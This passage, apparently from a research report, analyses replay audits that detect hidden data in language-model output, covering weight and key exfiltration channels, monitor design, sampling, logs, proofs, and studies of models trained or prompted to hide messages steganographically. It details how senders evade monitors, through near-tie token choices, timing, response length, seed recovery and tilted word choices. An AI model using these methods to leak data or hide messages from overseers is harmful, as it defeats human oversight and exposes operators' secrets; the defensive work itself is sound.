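A sender could reach 17.2 bits per token only by choosing tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, which would produce obvious gibberish. Even without the audit, a sender avoiding notice was limited to the entropy of the text, which was 0.80 and 1.59 bits per token for the two chat models that Pang and Bai tested. The audit reduces that capacity by a factor of about 9 to 18, compared with 200 when measured from 17.2 bits. On open-ended web text the factor would be larger, because the entropy is higher, but the accepted sets would probably grow as well.

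The baseline also affects the estimated time to steal a model. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take about one day without the audit and over 200 days with it. The table repeats the estimate, assuming an average of four bytes of text per token and an attacker who controls every server (own calculation).

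| Sender | Bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends any token, with no audit | 17.2 | 540 GB | 2 days |
| Matches normal chat text, with no audit | 0.80–1.59 | 25–50 GB | 20–40 days |
| Uses all accepted tokens, with the audit | 0.09 | 2.7 GB | About a year |

So the audit lengthens the leak from weeks to a year, which is still useful. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that take days or weeks, which give security staff time to react, from leaks that take months or years, by which time the stolen model may be obsolete.

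The choice of baseline can also make a weak setting look strong. To illustrate how to read the threshold curve, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that accepting a 0.1 percent false alarm rate might bring the limit below 1 bit per token, compared with 16. But one of the chat models above has only 0.80 bits of entropy per token, so a 1-bit limit might not reduce how much a careful sender could hide in that model's output.

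The comparison somewhat understates the audit's effect, because it sets the most that senders could hide under an audit against what real schemes hid without one. Measurements of actual senders under an audit help correct for this.

### What senders achieved under replay

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested two kinds of sender on four models. One knew the seed and deviated from it only at near-ties, using tokens that Rinberg and colleagues' threshold would classify as safe. The other couldn't see the seed, so it chose plausible tokens without knowing which one the verifier expected.

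The monitor combines evidence from many responses. In honest traffic, 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed from the replay, and between 41 and 87 percent of responses contained at least one difference, so a difference alone is weak evidence of a hidden message. The monitor therefore records whether each response contains a difference at a position where the verifier's top two tokens were far apart. It does this for seven levels of the gap between those tokens, after estimating from trusted traffic how often honest responses reach each level.

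The evidence for each level starts at 1. A response can multiply that evidence by a factor above 1 if it reaches the level, or below 1 if it doesn't. The monitor raises an alarm when the average evidence over the seven levels reaches 200.

For honest traffic, the factors make the evidence behave like the money of a gambler who has no advantage. Such a gambler, starting with 1 dollar, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, however long they play. Errors in the initial estimates add at most another 0.5 percent, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software stay the same as during calibration.

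The table shows the results for simulated streams of 250 responses. For senders who knew the seed, each cell gives the bits per token and, in brackets, the share of streams that raised an alarm.

| Model | Without the seed: bits per token | Median responses before alarm | With the seed: lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.007 (0%) | 0.018 (46%) | 0.036 (100%) |
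| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.010 (0%) | 0.024 (0%) | 0.046 (2%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.010 (6%) | 0.026 (100%) | 0.047 (100%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.007 (0%) | 0.017 (0%) | 0.030 (0%) |

On every model, the audit quickly caught senders who didn't have the seed, because many of their mismatches occurred where noise in honest generation rarely causes one. Keeping the seed away from the part of the server that chooses the tokens is therefore valuable, although an attacker who controls the whole machine would probably find the seed.

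A sender who knows the seed can hide among the honest mismatches. The two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had three to four times the mismatch rate of the others, and the monitor almost never caught the sender on them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, these results and the accepted-set count together suggest that a sender's real capacity is between 0.03 and 0.09 bits per token. This range is rough because the two experiments used different detectors, although their prompts were similar and their sampling settings were the same.

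No honest stream raised an alarm, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built all 1,000 streams for each model by resampling the same 250 responses, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would give.

They also tried a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, using the classes that Rinberg and colleagues defined. It flagged 98 to 100 percent of honest streams. This is consistent with the false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token, because a stream of 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contains about 70,000 tokens, which would produce seven false alarms on average (own calculation). Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this rule.

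The same rule raised no alarms for senders without the seed. These senders used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so all their deviations counted as suspicious rather than dangerous, and an operator who watches only for dangerous tokens would miss them.

Both senders needed a receiver who could see the probabilities of the top few tokens, which some services return along with the text. Withholding these probabilities blocks the decoders used in the experiment, but a sender could still switch to a slower code that needs only the text. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface does not return them and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3 models.

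Even a low rate is enough to leak a small secret. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who steals an encrypted backup of the weights by another route and then needs only the decryption key. At the ceiling of 43 bits per response, a 256-bit key fits in six responses. The sender on Qwen3-30B-A3B that never triggered an alarm sent about 2,100 bits in 250 responses, enough for eight keys (own calculations).

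## Deciding how much to check and what the checker must be trusted with

The limits on hidden bits apply only to responses that the verifier replays. In a response that nobody checks, a sender can use the full entropy of the text, which is 50 to 100 bytes in a 500-token chat answer. An operator who can't replay everything has to decide how many responses to check and how to pick them.

### How many responses to check

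Suppose a sender alters a fraction p of all responses and the verifier checks n of them at random. The chance that every checked response is unaltered is (1 − p)^n. To include at least one altered response with probability c, the verifier needs

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1 percent and c = 99 percent, the answer is 459, which Rinberg and colleagues round to 460. The number is the same whether the service sends a million responses or a billion.

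One altered response may not be enough evidence, because unaltered responses also contain mismatches. The number of altered responses in the sample follows a binomial distribution, and the auditor must check about 12,460 responses to have a 99 percent chance of including at least 100 altered ones. A sample of that size contains 125 on average, and the extra 25 allow for samples that contain fewer than average.

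Rinberg and colleagues also consider a service that sends one terabyte of text a day in 500 million messages of about 2 kilobytes each. If 1 percent of the messages are altered, about 108,000 random checks would include at least 1,000 altered ones with 99 percent probability. Those checks would cover about 0.02 percent of a day's traffic (own calculation).

All these figures depend on the fraction of responses that the sender alters, and a sender with a short message needs to alter very few. The table gives the chance that the verifier checks at least one altered response (own calculation).

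| Altered responses | Hidden data | 1 in 10,000 checked | 1 in 100 checked | 1 in 10 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–100 bytes | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 5–10 KB | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5–1 MB | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 50–100 MB | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Leaking a terabyte of weights would take 10 to 20 billion responses at this rate, so even sparse checks would include many of them. A 32-byte encryption key fits in one response, and the chance of checking that response is the fraction of responses checked. An operator worried about keys has to replay every response or keep the keys away from the servers.

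Rinberg and colleagues compare spot checks to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They note that this uncertainty doesn't deter a sender who can get everything out in a single action, such as one with a short key to leak.

### Picking responses the server can't predict

If the server can tell which responses the verifier will check, it can hide data in the others. Checking every hundredth response therefore fails. Picking responses by a public hash of their text also fails, because the server can compute the hash first and alter only the responses that won't be checked.

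*Seal, Then Sample* measured a similar attack on a system in which a prover commits to a model's intermediate results and a hash of the commitment selects which parts the prover has to prove. On GPT-2, a dishonest prover could try a new commitment every 12.5 milliseconds. If one selection in 1,000 missed the faked part, the prover would take about 12.5 seconds on average to get such a selection (own calculation).

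The gateway should log the response first. A trusted generator then selects which responses to check, using a secret key or fresh random numbers. *Seal, Then Sample* also requires that retrying a request never trigger a new selection. Replay has an advantage over systems where the server must supply a proof, because the verifier works from the log and never has to tell the server which responses it picked.

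### What a replay costs

Reading a token in a single pass is cheaper than generating it by some factor r, which Rinberg and colleagues put at 3 to 10. For a prompt of P tokens and a response of R tokens, the server reads the prompt and generates the response, while the verifier reads both. The cost of a replay as a share of the original cost is

(P + R) / (P + rR)

| Prompt and response | r = 3 | r = 10 |
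|---|---|---|
| 100 and 500 tokens | 38% | 12% |
| 10,000 and 500 tokens | 91% | 70% |

Long prompts increase the compute needed for replay relative to the server's original run, because the server already reads prompts in a single pass (own calculations). If the server also reuses stored results for prompts with the same beginning, a verifier that doesn't could use more compute than the server did.

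Spot checks take little compute in either case. With short prompts, the 108,000 daily checks would need one verifying processor for every 12,000 to 40,000 that serve users (own calculation). Keeping the verifier isolated and secure is probably the main expense.

### Checking before or after release

The operator can hold each response until it passes, or release it at once and check it later.

| | Everything, before release | Everything, afterwards | Random sample, afterwards |
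|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the user | Wait for the text and its replay | None | None |
| Added computing, short prompts | 12–38% | 12–38%, at quiet times if preferred | 12–38% of the share checked |
| What has escaped before a flag | Only what accepted tokens can carry | Everything sent since the last check | The same, plus what unchecked responses carried earlier |

Chat services usually show tokens as the model writes them. If the checker had to replay the whole answer before the user saw any of it, a 500-token answer written at 50 tokens per second would take 10 seconds to appear, plus the replay time. Releasing the text in checked blocks of 50 tokens cuts the first wait to about a second plus the replay (own calculation), although checking small blocks loses some of the speed of replaying the whole answer in a single pass.

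False alarms are also more disruptive when answers are checked before release. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, the verifier holds back about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers. Regenerating an answer with the same seed on the same machine may well produce the same disputed token. The operator could instead have a trusted machine generate the replacement, so the server no longer chooses the tokens.

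Checking text after it has been sent is good enough against theft of the weights. A sender who makes the output look like normal chat text on every server could leak 25 to 50 gigabytes in a day, so a daily audit would find the leak after 2.5 to 5 percent of a one-terabyte model had been sent (own calculation). A later check doesn't protect an encryption key, because the attacker would already have it.

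### What the operator has to trust

An attacker who controls the verifier can make every response pass. Rinberg and colleagues recommend simple verifier code that rarely changes, and possibly several verifiers run by separate teams on isolated machines. After a suspected break-in, the operator can use a version of the code from before the attack. The reference weights need the same protection, since a replay can't detect the tampering if someone has put the same altered weights on both the server and the verifier.

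The verifier is also another place from which an attacker could steal the weights. Its output can be restricted to one bit per response, a pass or a fail. At 500 million responses a day, that output could carry at most 62.5 megabytes a day, so leaking a terabyte through it would take about 44 years (own calculation).

The log has to contain every response exactly as it was sent. An attacker could leave a response out, log an honest response while sending a different one, or change the record afterwards. Rinberg and colleagues propose storing the records in a Merkle tree, which hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. Changing any record changes that value. With 500 million records, 29 hashes are enough to show that a record is in the tree (own calculation). A second tree covers the model versions. The logging device signs the hashes, and other systems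 keep copies of the ones they receive, so an attacker would have to compromise many systems to rewrite the log.

A Merkle tree can't show that a record was true when the gateway wrote it. The gateway should therefore write each record from the same data it sends, and store the record before sending anything.

The rule that every response must answer a logged request doesn't stop an accomplice from sending requests, so Rinberg and colleagues combine it with identity checks on customers. The gateway should also allow only one response per request, because otherwise the number of responses could carry a message.

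The token scores don't cover timing. If a server can send each token either on time or slightly late, 500 tokens can carry up to 500 bits, more than ten times the 43 bits that the accepted tokens allow (own calculation). The gateway can close this channel by collecting the tokens and releasing them at a steady pace, in blocks of a fixed size.

A response's length can also carry information. A server that can cut off a 500-token response at any point can send about 9 bits by choosing where to stop (own calculation), even though every token up to that point passes replay. For this reason, Solberg includes the stopping rule in the statement to be proved. A replay audit should also check that each response ends with a stop token or at the maximum length, and it should count broken connections.

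### Combining scores across users and machines

If a sender changes only a few tokens per response, the operator may detect the changes only by combining results from many responses, grouped to match how the sender spread the message across them.

Suppose 0.5 percent of honest tokens are suspicious, so an average 500-token response contains 2.5. One sender adds one suspicious token to each of 1,000 responses, all from the same processor but to different users. No user's count looks unusual, but the processor's count, normally 2,500 give or take 50, rises by 1,000. Another sender adds ten suspicious tokens to each of 100 responses for one user, and each response comes from a different busy processor. Each processor's count rises by only ten, while the user's count rises from about 250 to 1,250 (own calculations, assuming independent errors).

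Whether an audit catches a few altered tokens also depends on the statistic it uses to summarize suspicion scores. An average can hide them, and the 90th percentile ignores them if they make up less than 10 percent of the total. The maximum reacts to a single altered token, but also to any honest token that gets the worst possible score.

Using many groupings at once raises the number of false alarms. With a million users and a 1 percent false alarm rate for each, 10,000 honest users would be flagged. The monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, which raises an alarm when its average evidence reaches 200, suggests a way to avoid this. Its guarantee also holds for an average over 1,000 users and processors, so one group would have to reach 200,000 to raise the alarm on its own. Because the evidence multiplies from one response to the next, that takes about 2.3 times as many responses as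 reaching 200 (own calculation), a modest increase given that the monitor doesn't know where the sender is.

### Responding to a flag

A flag is a reason to investigate, since it may come from an attack, a software fault or an unusual but legitimate task. Rinberg and colleagues would first slow down the user or machine. If the flags continue, the operator can isolate the machine, inspect its code and access logs, and talk to the user. Flags on several systems at once call for a full incident response.

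Staff should run two inexpensive tests first. Replaying the response on a second matched machine can show whether the verifier was at fault. Moving the user's requests to another server shows whether the flags follow the user or stay with the machine. A compromised server is at least as likely an explanation as a dishonest customer, so staff shouldn't begin by suspending the account.

Rinberg and colleagues propose limiting how much private text staff read by counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change after each time window. Staff would review only the pseudonyms whose count exceeds a set limit. A patient sender could still avoid review by staying below the limit in every window. Keeping a separate long-term total for each processor would help detect this without tracking users.

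### Auditors who may not see the weights

An ordinary replay needs the weights, but a regulator or customer may want to check the draw without access to them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then proves that those weights produced a given response. The proof has to cover the draw as well as the probabilities, because a proof of the probabilities alone, like an activation fingerprint, can't rule out hidden messages.

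| System | Proves the draw | Hides the weights | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable (Solberg) | Yes, and the stopping rule | No | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 32-billion-parameter model |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | No | Yes | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt, 400-billion-parameter model |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | By spot checks, with a tolerance | Intended, not yet proved for the fastest version | 450 seconds, 0.6-billion-parameter model |
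| *Seal, Then Sample* | Only picks the most likely token | No | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts, 70-billion-parameter model |

The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026), which also gives a time of about 21 seconds for checking the proof. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof covers a single token and assumes the model always picks the most likely one. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, but its main algorithm ends with the output scores, before any token is drawn.

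Song's system can work with ordinary floating-point servers, but it has to tolerate some tokens that break the sampling rule. At the default setting, just under half of the tokens in every response may do so. Most of the entropy in chat text is in a minority of positions, so half the tokens could carry most of a hidden message. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. It would still allow about 50 freely chosen tokens in a 500-token response.

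*Seal, Then Sample* also leaves some parts unchecked, because it always proves the parts next to the prompt and the answer but only a random sample of those in between. In the 70-billion-parameter run, a single faked part in between had a 3 in 161 chance of being selected. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Solberg gets an exact proof by running the whole model, not just the draw, in integer arithmetic, so only one token is acceptable at each position. The integer model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 8.3 percent higher than the original model's, and the two models' top choices match at 86.3 percent of positions. The proofs also gradually reveal the weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are public.

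A company that audits itself could use the integer model without the proofs, and replay would be exact even across different types of processor. In Solberg's tests, the integer model generated text slightly faster than an 8-bit floating-point version when serving one request, and at 79 percent of that version's speed when serving 32.

Proving takes far longer than replay. Solberg's server processes a 4,096-token prompt in a single 1.24-second pass, and proving that many tokens takes about 75 times as long (own calculation). Song reports 71 to 93 times as long for FlashProve. At public GPU prices, one of Solberg's 4,096-token proofs costs 6.4 cents.

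Proofs can also leak data. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes per request, and zero-knowledge proofs contain random values that hide the secret inputs. A compromised prover could replace some of these values with encrypted data, as a dishonest signer does with the random number in a signature. An operator worried about theft should keep the proofs inside the building or send them only to the auditor.

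Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy or address a different problem. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few that the verifier picks. The revealed data includes some of the weights. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. *Maverick* lets a client check the server's work on a model of about 400 gigabytes using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data, without extra work by the server. The stored data includes the model's embedding table, which is part of the weights.

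Private inference hides the user's prompt from the server. For models with public weights, *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) splits the work between two servers that must not collude. The client needs only 179 megabytes of storage to use a 70-billion-parameter model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on top of such privacy methods, but notes that computing jointly across several parties adds significant overhead, much of it from communication.

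For now, an outside auditor checking a secret model's random draws would do better with a replay machine in the operator's building. The auditor supplies the code, picks the responses and sees only the scores, while the machine checks its weights against a published commitment. Protected hardware can keep either side from tampering, but Song points out that both must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

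## What a model can still signal through its choice of content

Replay can't catch a hidden message that comes from the model itself, because the verifier runs the same weights and gets the same words. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case because their method detects deviations from the model's expected behaviour, and the message is part of that behaviour.

A model may send hidden messages because someone trained it to leak information, because a user asked it to hide something, or because training for another purpose accidentally taught it to signal. In each case, the token scores look normal.

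### What a fixed seed rules out

Apart from numerical noise, the weights W, the complete input x and the seed s determine the response y:

y = f(W, x, s), so H(y | W, x, s) = 0

H is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the weights, the input and the seed. H is zero, so a reader can learn only about those three things from the response. The seed is a random number that no sender chose, so any useful secret has to come from the weights or the input.

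An intruder who wants to leak a password file through honestly sampled text first has to get the file into the model's input, where the gateway logs it. The model keeps nothing between requests, so a document it processed in the morning can't influence an answer in the afternoon unless a memory feature puts the document, or notes about it, back into the prompt. If a key leaks, investigators can search the log for requests whose input contained it.

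Besides the user's question, the input usually includes the operator's hidden instructions, documents that a search tool found and the results of any programs the model ran. An assistant that works with a company's files may receive customer records and passwords before it writes to an outsider.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users see only a summary or nothing. The server draws the reasoning tokens with the same seed, so they add no new source of secrets. But the reasoning can contain private facts from the input, and the visible answer can signal them. The verifier has to replay the reasoning along with the answer, because the answer's probabilities depend on it.

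A fixed seed also stops a model from inventing a secret that the auditor can't recover. If one copy of a model makes up a random code word in its hidden reasoning and tries to pass it to another copy, the auditor can replay the reasoning from the logged seed and get the same code word. A code that training has built into the weights is harder to find. The auditor has the weights too, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to read the code from them.

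Investigators can also use the fixed seed to experiment, by changing a key in the logged input and generating the answer again with the same seed. If the wording changes even though the question has nothing to do with the key, the key may be influencing the choice of words. One changed word is weak evidence, because any change to the input shifts all the probabilities slightly, which can change the word chosen when two were nearly tied.

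### Counting the bits in a choice of content

As with accepted tokens, a choice among M equally acceptable answers carries at most log₂ M bits. A list of ten items whose order doesn't matter can be written in 3,628,800 orders, so its order can carry up to 21.8 bits (own calculation).

Tailor states the converse as a theorem about groups of AI agents. If a policy allows M different plans, and the agents can use each plan to stand for one of M equally likely hidden states without decoding errors, their messages leak at least log₂ M bits. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it shows that public randomness doesn't help while the sender can still choose the plan.

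Tailor attributes a loosely controlled message's capacity to carry hidden information to the choice between alternative names for a tool, the order of the data fields, and the choice of plan. A strict format largely removes the first two sources but leaves the third. In the experiments, leakage was concentrated in planning and tool-use tasks, which allow many acceptable answers.

Suppose a model can make ten two-way choices in each response, so each response can carry 10 bits. The table shows how many responses the model would need to send secrets of different sizes (own calculation).

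| Secret | Size | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 13 |
| Short document, uncompressed | 2 kilobytes | 1,600 |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 800 billion |

A service that sends 500 million responses a day would take over four years to send the weights, even if every response carried its 10 bits to the same receiver. The model also can't simply copy its weights into its answers. Its computation uses them, but they aren't in the text it processes, so someone would probably have to supply them as input. Keys and short private facts are much more realistic targets for a model that signals through content.

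The figure of 13 responses assumes that each one carries a different part of the key, but a model has no record of which parts it has already sent. If each response carried a randomly chosen part, with a label the receiver could recognize, the receiver would need about 41 responses on average to collect all 13 (own calculation). Each response also has to come from a request whose input contains the key.

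A model could hide more than the ten bits in the example. Suppose a monitor has an honest model for comparison and checks that the suspect model's answers, averaged over all possible secrets, follow the honest model's distribution. The suspect model can then hide at most as many bits as the entropy of the honest text. That entropy is 400 to 800 bits per chat answer, which is enough for a whole key.

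Entropy computed from the suspect model's own probabilities does not measure how much the model can signal through its choice of content, because that entropy is close to zero for a model that always follows its secret. Tailor makes the related point that predictable text would be safe if each task had exactly one acceptable continuation, but real tasks rarely stay that narrow for long.

### When the model only tilts a choice

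A model can signal a hidden bit by making one word only somewhat more likely than another. Suppose an honest model would write "begin" or "start" with equal probability. A dishonest one writes "begin" 60 percent of the time when the hidden bit is 0 and 40 percent of the time when it is 1. If both bits are equally common, each word still appears about half the time overall, so counting the words across all responses doesn't reveal the signal.

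A receiver who doesn't know the seed can only guess the more likely bit from the word, and is wrong 40 percent of the time. Each word therefore carries 1 − h(0.4), or about 0.03 bits, where h is the entropy of a yes/no choice (own calculation, like the other figures for tilted choices below).

A receiver who knows the seed can compute the random number u for that position. With the inverse transform sampler, the interval for "begin" runs from 0 to 0.6 if the bit is 0, and from 0 to 0.4 if the bit is 1.

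| Random number u | Word if the bit is 0 | Word if the bit is 1 | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | "begin" | "begin" | Nothing |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | "begin" | "start" | The bit |
| Above 0.6 | "start" | "start" | Nothing |

The random number falls in the middle range 20 percent of the time, so the receiver gets 0.2 bits on average, about seven times as much as without the seed. The Gumbel-max sampler gives the same result for a choice between two words.

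The next table repeats the calculation for other tilts. The last two columns show how many such choices a model would need to signal a 128-bit key with an ideal code.

| Probabilities of the two words | Bits without the seed | Bits with the seed | Choices for a key, without the seed | Choices for a key, with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 440,000 | 6,400 |
| 55/45 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 18,000 | 1,280 |
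| 60/40 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 4,400 | 640 |
| 75/25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 680 | 256 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 130 | 128 |

Knowing the seed helps a receiver most when the tilt is small. Halving a small tilt halves what a receiver with the seed learns, but cuts what a receiver without the seed learns to about a quarter. Small tilts are also the hardest for an auditor to tell from an ordinary preference for one word.

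Lowering the temperature makes a model's signals clearer. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60/40 choice becomes 69/31, and a receiver without the seed gets 0.11 bits instead of 0.03. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the likelier word, so even a 51/49 tilt sends a full bit. Setting the temperature to zero closes the token-choice channel, but it also removes the random noise that would have garbled the model's own signals. It is therefore worth doing if the concern is a compromised server, but not if the concern is an untrustworthy model.

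### What published seeds give away

Publishing the seed with every response makes slight tilts in the model's probabilities much easier to read. With ten 60/40 choices per response, a receiver would need about 64 responses to get a 128-bit key, compared with 440 if the seeds stay secret. Keeping the seeds secret doesn't help if the hidden message determines the model's choice nearly every time.

The receiver also has to know roughly where the interval boundaries lie, which in practice requires a copy of the model. Anyone can get a copy if the weights are public. If the model is proprietary, the receiver would need a good imitation.

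A receiver can often recover a 32-bit seed from the text, even if the seed is withheld. Mächtle and colleagues ran their main experiments on the inverse transform sampler, but also confirmed that the seed search works with the kind of sampler vLLM uses.

A receiver could recover the seed from most of the text and then use it to read the few tilted words. The receiver wouldn't know the whole prompt, because the secret is part of it. This resembles the harder setting in Mächtle and colleagues' work, where recovery worked only on long responses sampled without a top-p filter. Nobody has tested this attack, but an operator can avoid it by using long seeds.

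An operator can give outside auditors the seeds privately. If it has to publish them, it could wait until staff have replaced every key and password in the logged inputs. Waiting protects private documents less, because they may remain sensitive for years.

Token probabilities reveal even more than seeds do. A receiver who sees that "begin" had a probability of 0.6 learns the hidden bit with certainty, whichever word the sampler picked. If a service returns these probabilities with its text, a 60/40 tilt conveys a full bit instead of 0.03 bits. The verifier computes the same probabilities during replay, so the operator should protect the verifier's stored results as carefully as the seeds.

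### Models trained to leak their input

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide parts of their input in their output. In their scenario, an attacker trains an open model this way and offers it for download as a useful tool. A company then uses the model on internal documents and publishes or emails the results. The attacker only has to read the results to get the hidden information, and the company doesn't know it is leaking anything.

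Meier and colleagues used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Ministral. Each prompt began with a secret of four lowercase letters, followed by an everyday question, and the model had system instructions never to mention the secret. They trained each model on about 405,000 examples, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which uses less computation and trains only a small add-on. They then tested each model with secrets not in the training data.

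| Model and training | Secret fully recovered, questions seen in training | Secret fully recovered, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama, LoRA | 89.9% | 26.7% |
| Ministral, all weights | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| Ministral, LoRA | 65.9% | 15.2% |

The 87 percent success rate that the abstract reports for "held-out prompts" was measured on new secrets combined with questions used in training. With new questions, the fully trained models leaked the whole secret somewhat more than half the time. An attacker who knows what a company will use the model for could train on similar questions, so the higher figure may still apply to a narrow task such as summarizing reports.

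If the attacker can collect several responses for the same secret, errors mostly disappear. A majority vote over three responses recovered 97 to 100 percent of secrets from the fully trained models. These tests appear to have used questions from the training data.

Each of Meier and colleagues' secrets is one of 456,976 combinations of four lowercase letters, so it contains 18.8 bits of information. They describe the secrets as 32 bits long because each letter takes 8 bits in the standard ASCII code. The models sent each secret within the first 32 tokens, at about 0.59 bits per token. That is over six times the 0.09 bits per token that the accepted tokens allow under replay, and sending the secret this way would not lower the token scores (own calculations).

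The models were less accurate in conditions that differed from their training, though changing the label in front of the secret from "Key" to "Password" hardly mattered. With long unrelated text on both sides of the secret, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 71 percent. Guessing gets 50 percent, and at 71 percent each bit sent conveys only about 0.13 bits of information if the errors are independent (own calculation), although Meier and colleagues call this accuracy still high. Accuracy also fell to between 80 and 89 percent of bits when the Llama model trained with LoRA sent secrets of 40 to 64 bits.

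The results don't really support the abstract's additional claim that the models can evade human detection. Three annotators judged responses knowing that some might come from a compromised model. By majority vote, they classified 79 to 80 percent of single responses correctly, and when they saw an honest and a compromised response side by side, they picked the compromised one 86 to 91 percent of the time. They recognized compromised responses by their odd spelling and capitalization. Unsuspecting readers would probably notice much less, but the study didn't test any.

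The leaking models were also worse at ordinary tasks, most clearly on a benchmark for following precise formatting instructions, where the fully trained Ministral's score fell 55.3 percent. Its answers averaged 70 tokens instead of 176, partly because Meier and colleagues had kept the training examples short to save computing time.

A model may also learn to signal without anyone intending it. *Steganography in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the first demonstration that language models can develop robust hidden signalling when training rewards something else and hidden communication helps them get that reward.

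### Models that hide something on request

Models have been much less capable without special training. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models from six families, including Claude, GPT, Grok and DeepSeek. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a sequence of digits in the answer. The prompt gave the sequence and explained how to hide it. Karpov switched off the models' internal reasoning where possible.

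The table shows two of the best performers. The last column gives partial credit for each correct number.

| Hidden digits | Model | Whole sequence correct | Average share of numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | Grok Code Fast | 37% | 76% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 78% |
| 8 | Grok Code Fast | 23% | 65% |
| 16 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 29% |
| 16 | Grok Code Fast | 4% | 36% |
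| 26 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 26 | Grok Code Fast | 1% | 20% |

According to Karpov's text, no model got a whole sequence of 16 or more digits right, but the detailed results show that Grok Code Fast did so a few times.

The abstract highlights the 92 percent, but a receiver who needs the complete message would get it only 54 percent of the time. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. A four-digit sequence contains at most four numbers, so a response with a mistake can get at most 75 percent of them right. If 54 percent of responses are perfect, the average can't exceed about 89 percent (own calculation). Perhaps some responses contained every required digit plus extra ones, which would prevent an exact match without lowering the partial score.

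These sequences also carry less information than their length suggests, because the numbers go up in equal steps and the first two determine the rest. Karpov's eight-digit sequences carry far fewer than the 26.6 bits that eight freely chosen digits would carry (own calculation). The success rates include every correct encoding, whether or not a monitor noticed the hidden message.

A second experiment required the models to work out a hidden maths problem inside an answer to another question. All 83 attempts, by five models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed. GPT-5.2 got two final answers right, but Karpov attributes these to computation inside the model, because the hidden text didn't contain working steps. Karpov also cites an earlier test by Zolkowski and colleagues, which found evidence that models couldn't hide their reasoning while finding their way through a simple maze.

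Newer models within a family tended to do better. The average share of correct numbers, across all sequence lengths, rose from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But the GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then partly complied in the same answer.

For an audit concerned with keys, Karpov goes too far in concluding that operators of AI agents don't yet need to monitor for steganography. Long hidden reasoning is a much harder task than leaking ten bits at a time, and Meier and colleagues got far smaller models to leak after training. The strongest Claude model that Karpov tested is also several releases old.

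### What Anthropic has reported about its own models

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of whether the model hides information in the wording of its reasoning. The testers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase and let the model continue. If the exact wording had carried hidden working steps, the paraphrase would have destroyed them and the model would have solved fewer problems, but its performance didn't drop.

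Based on this result, Anthropic expects that the model doesn't generally put encoded content in its outputs either, though it says it has no direct evidence for this. Anthropic therefore thinks copies of the model probably couldn't send each other complex plans through hidden messages at a high rate.

The paraphrase test doesn't rule out signals in a model's choice of content. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a signal carried by the choice or order of facts could survive it. The test also checks whether the model uses hidden content for its own reasoning, which is weak evidence about whether it could send someone else a few bits at a time, enough to leak a key.

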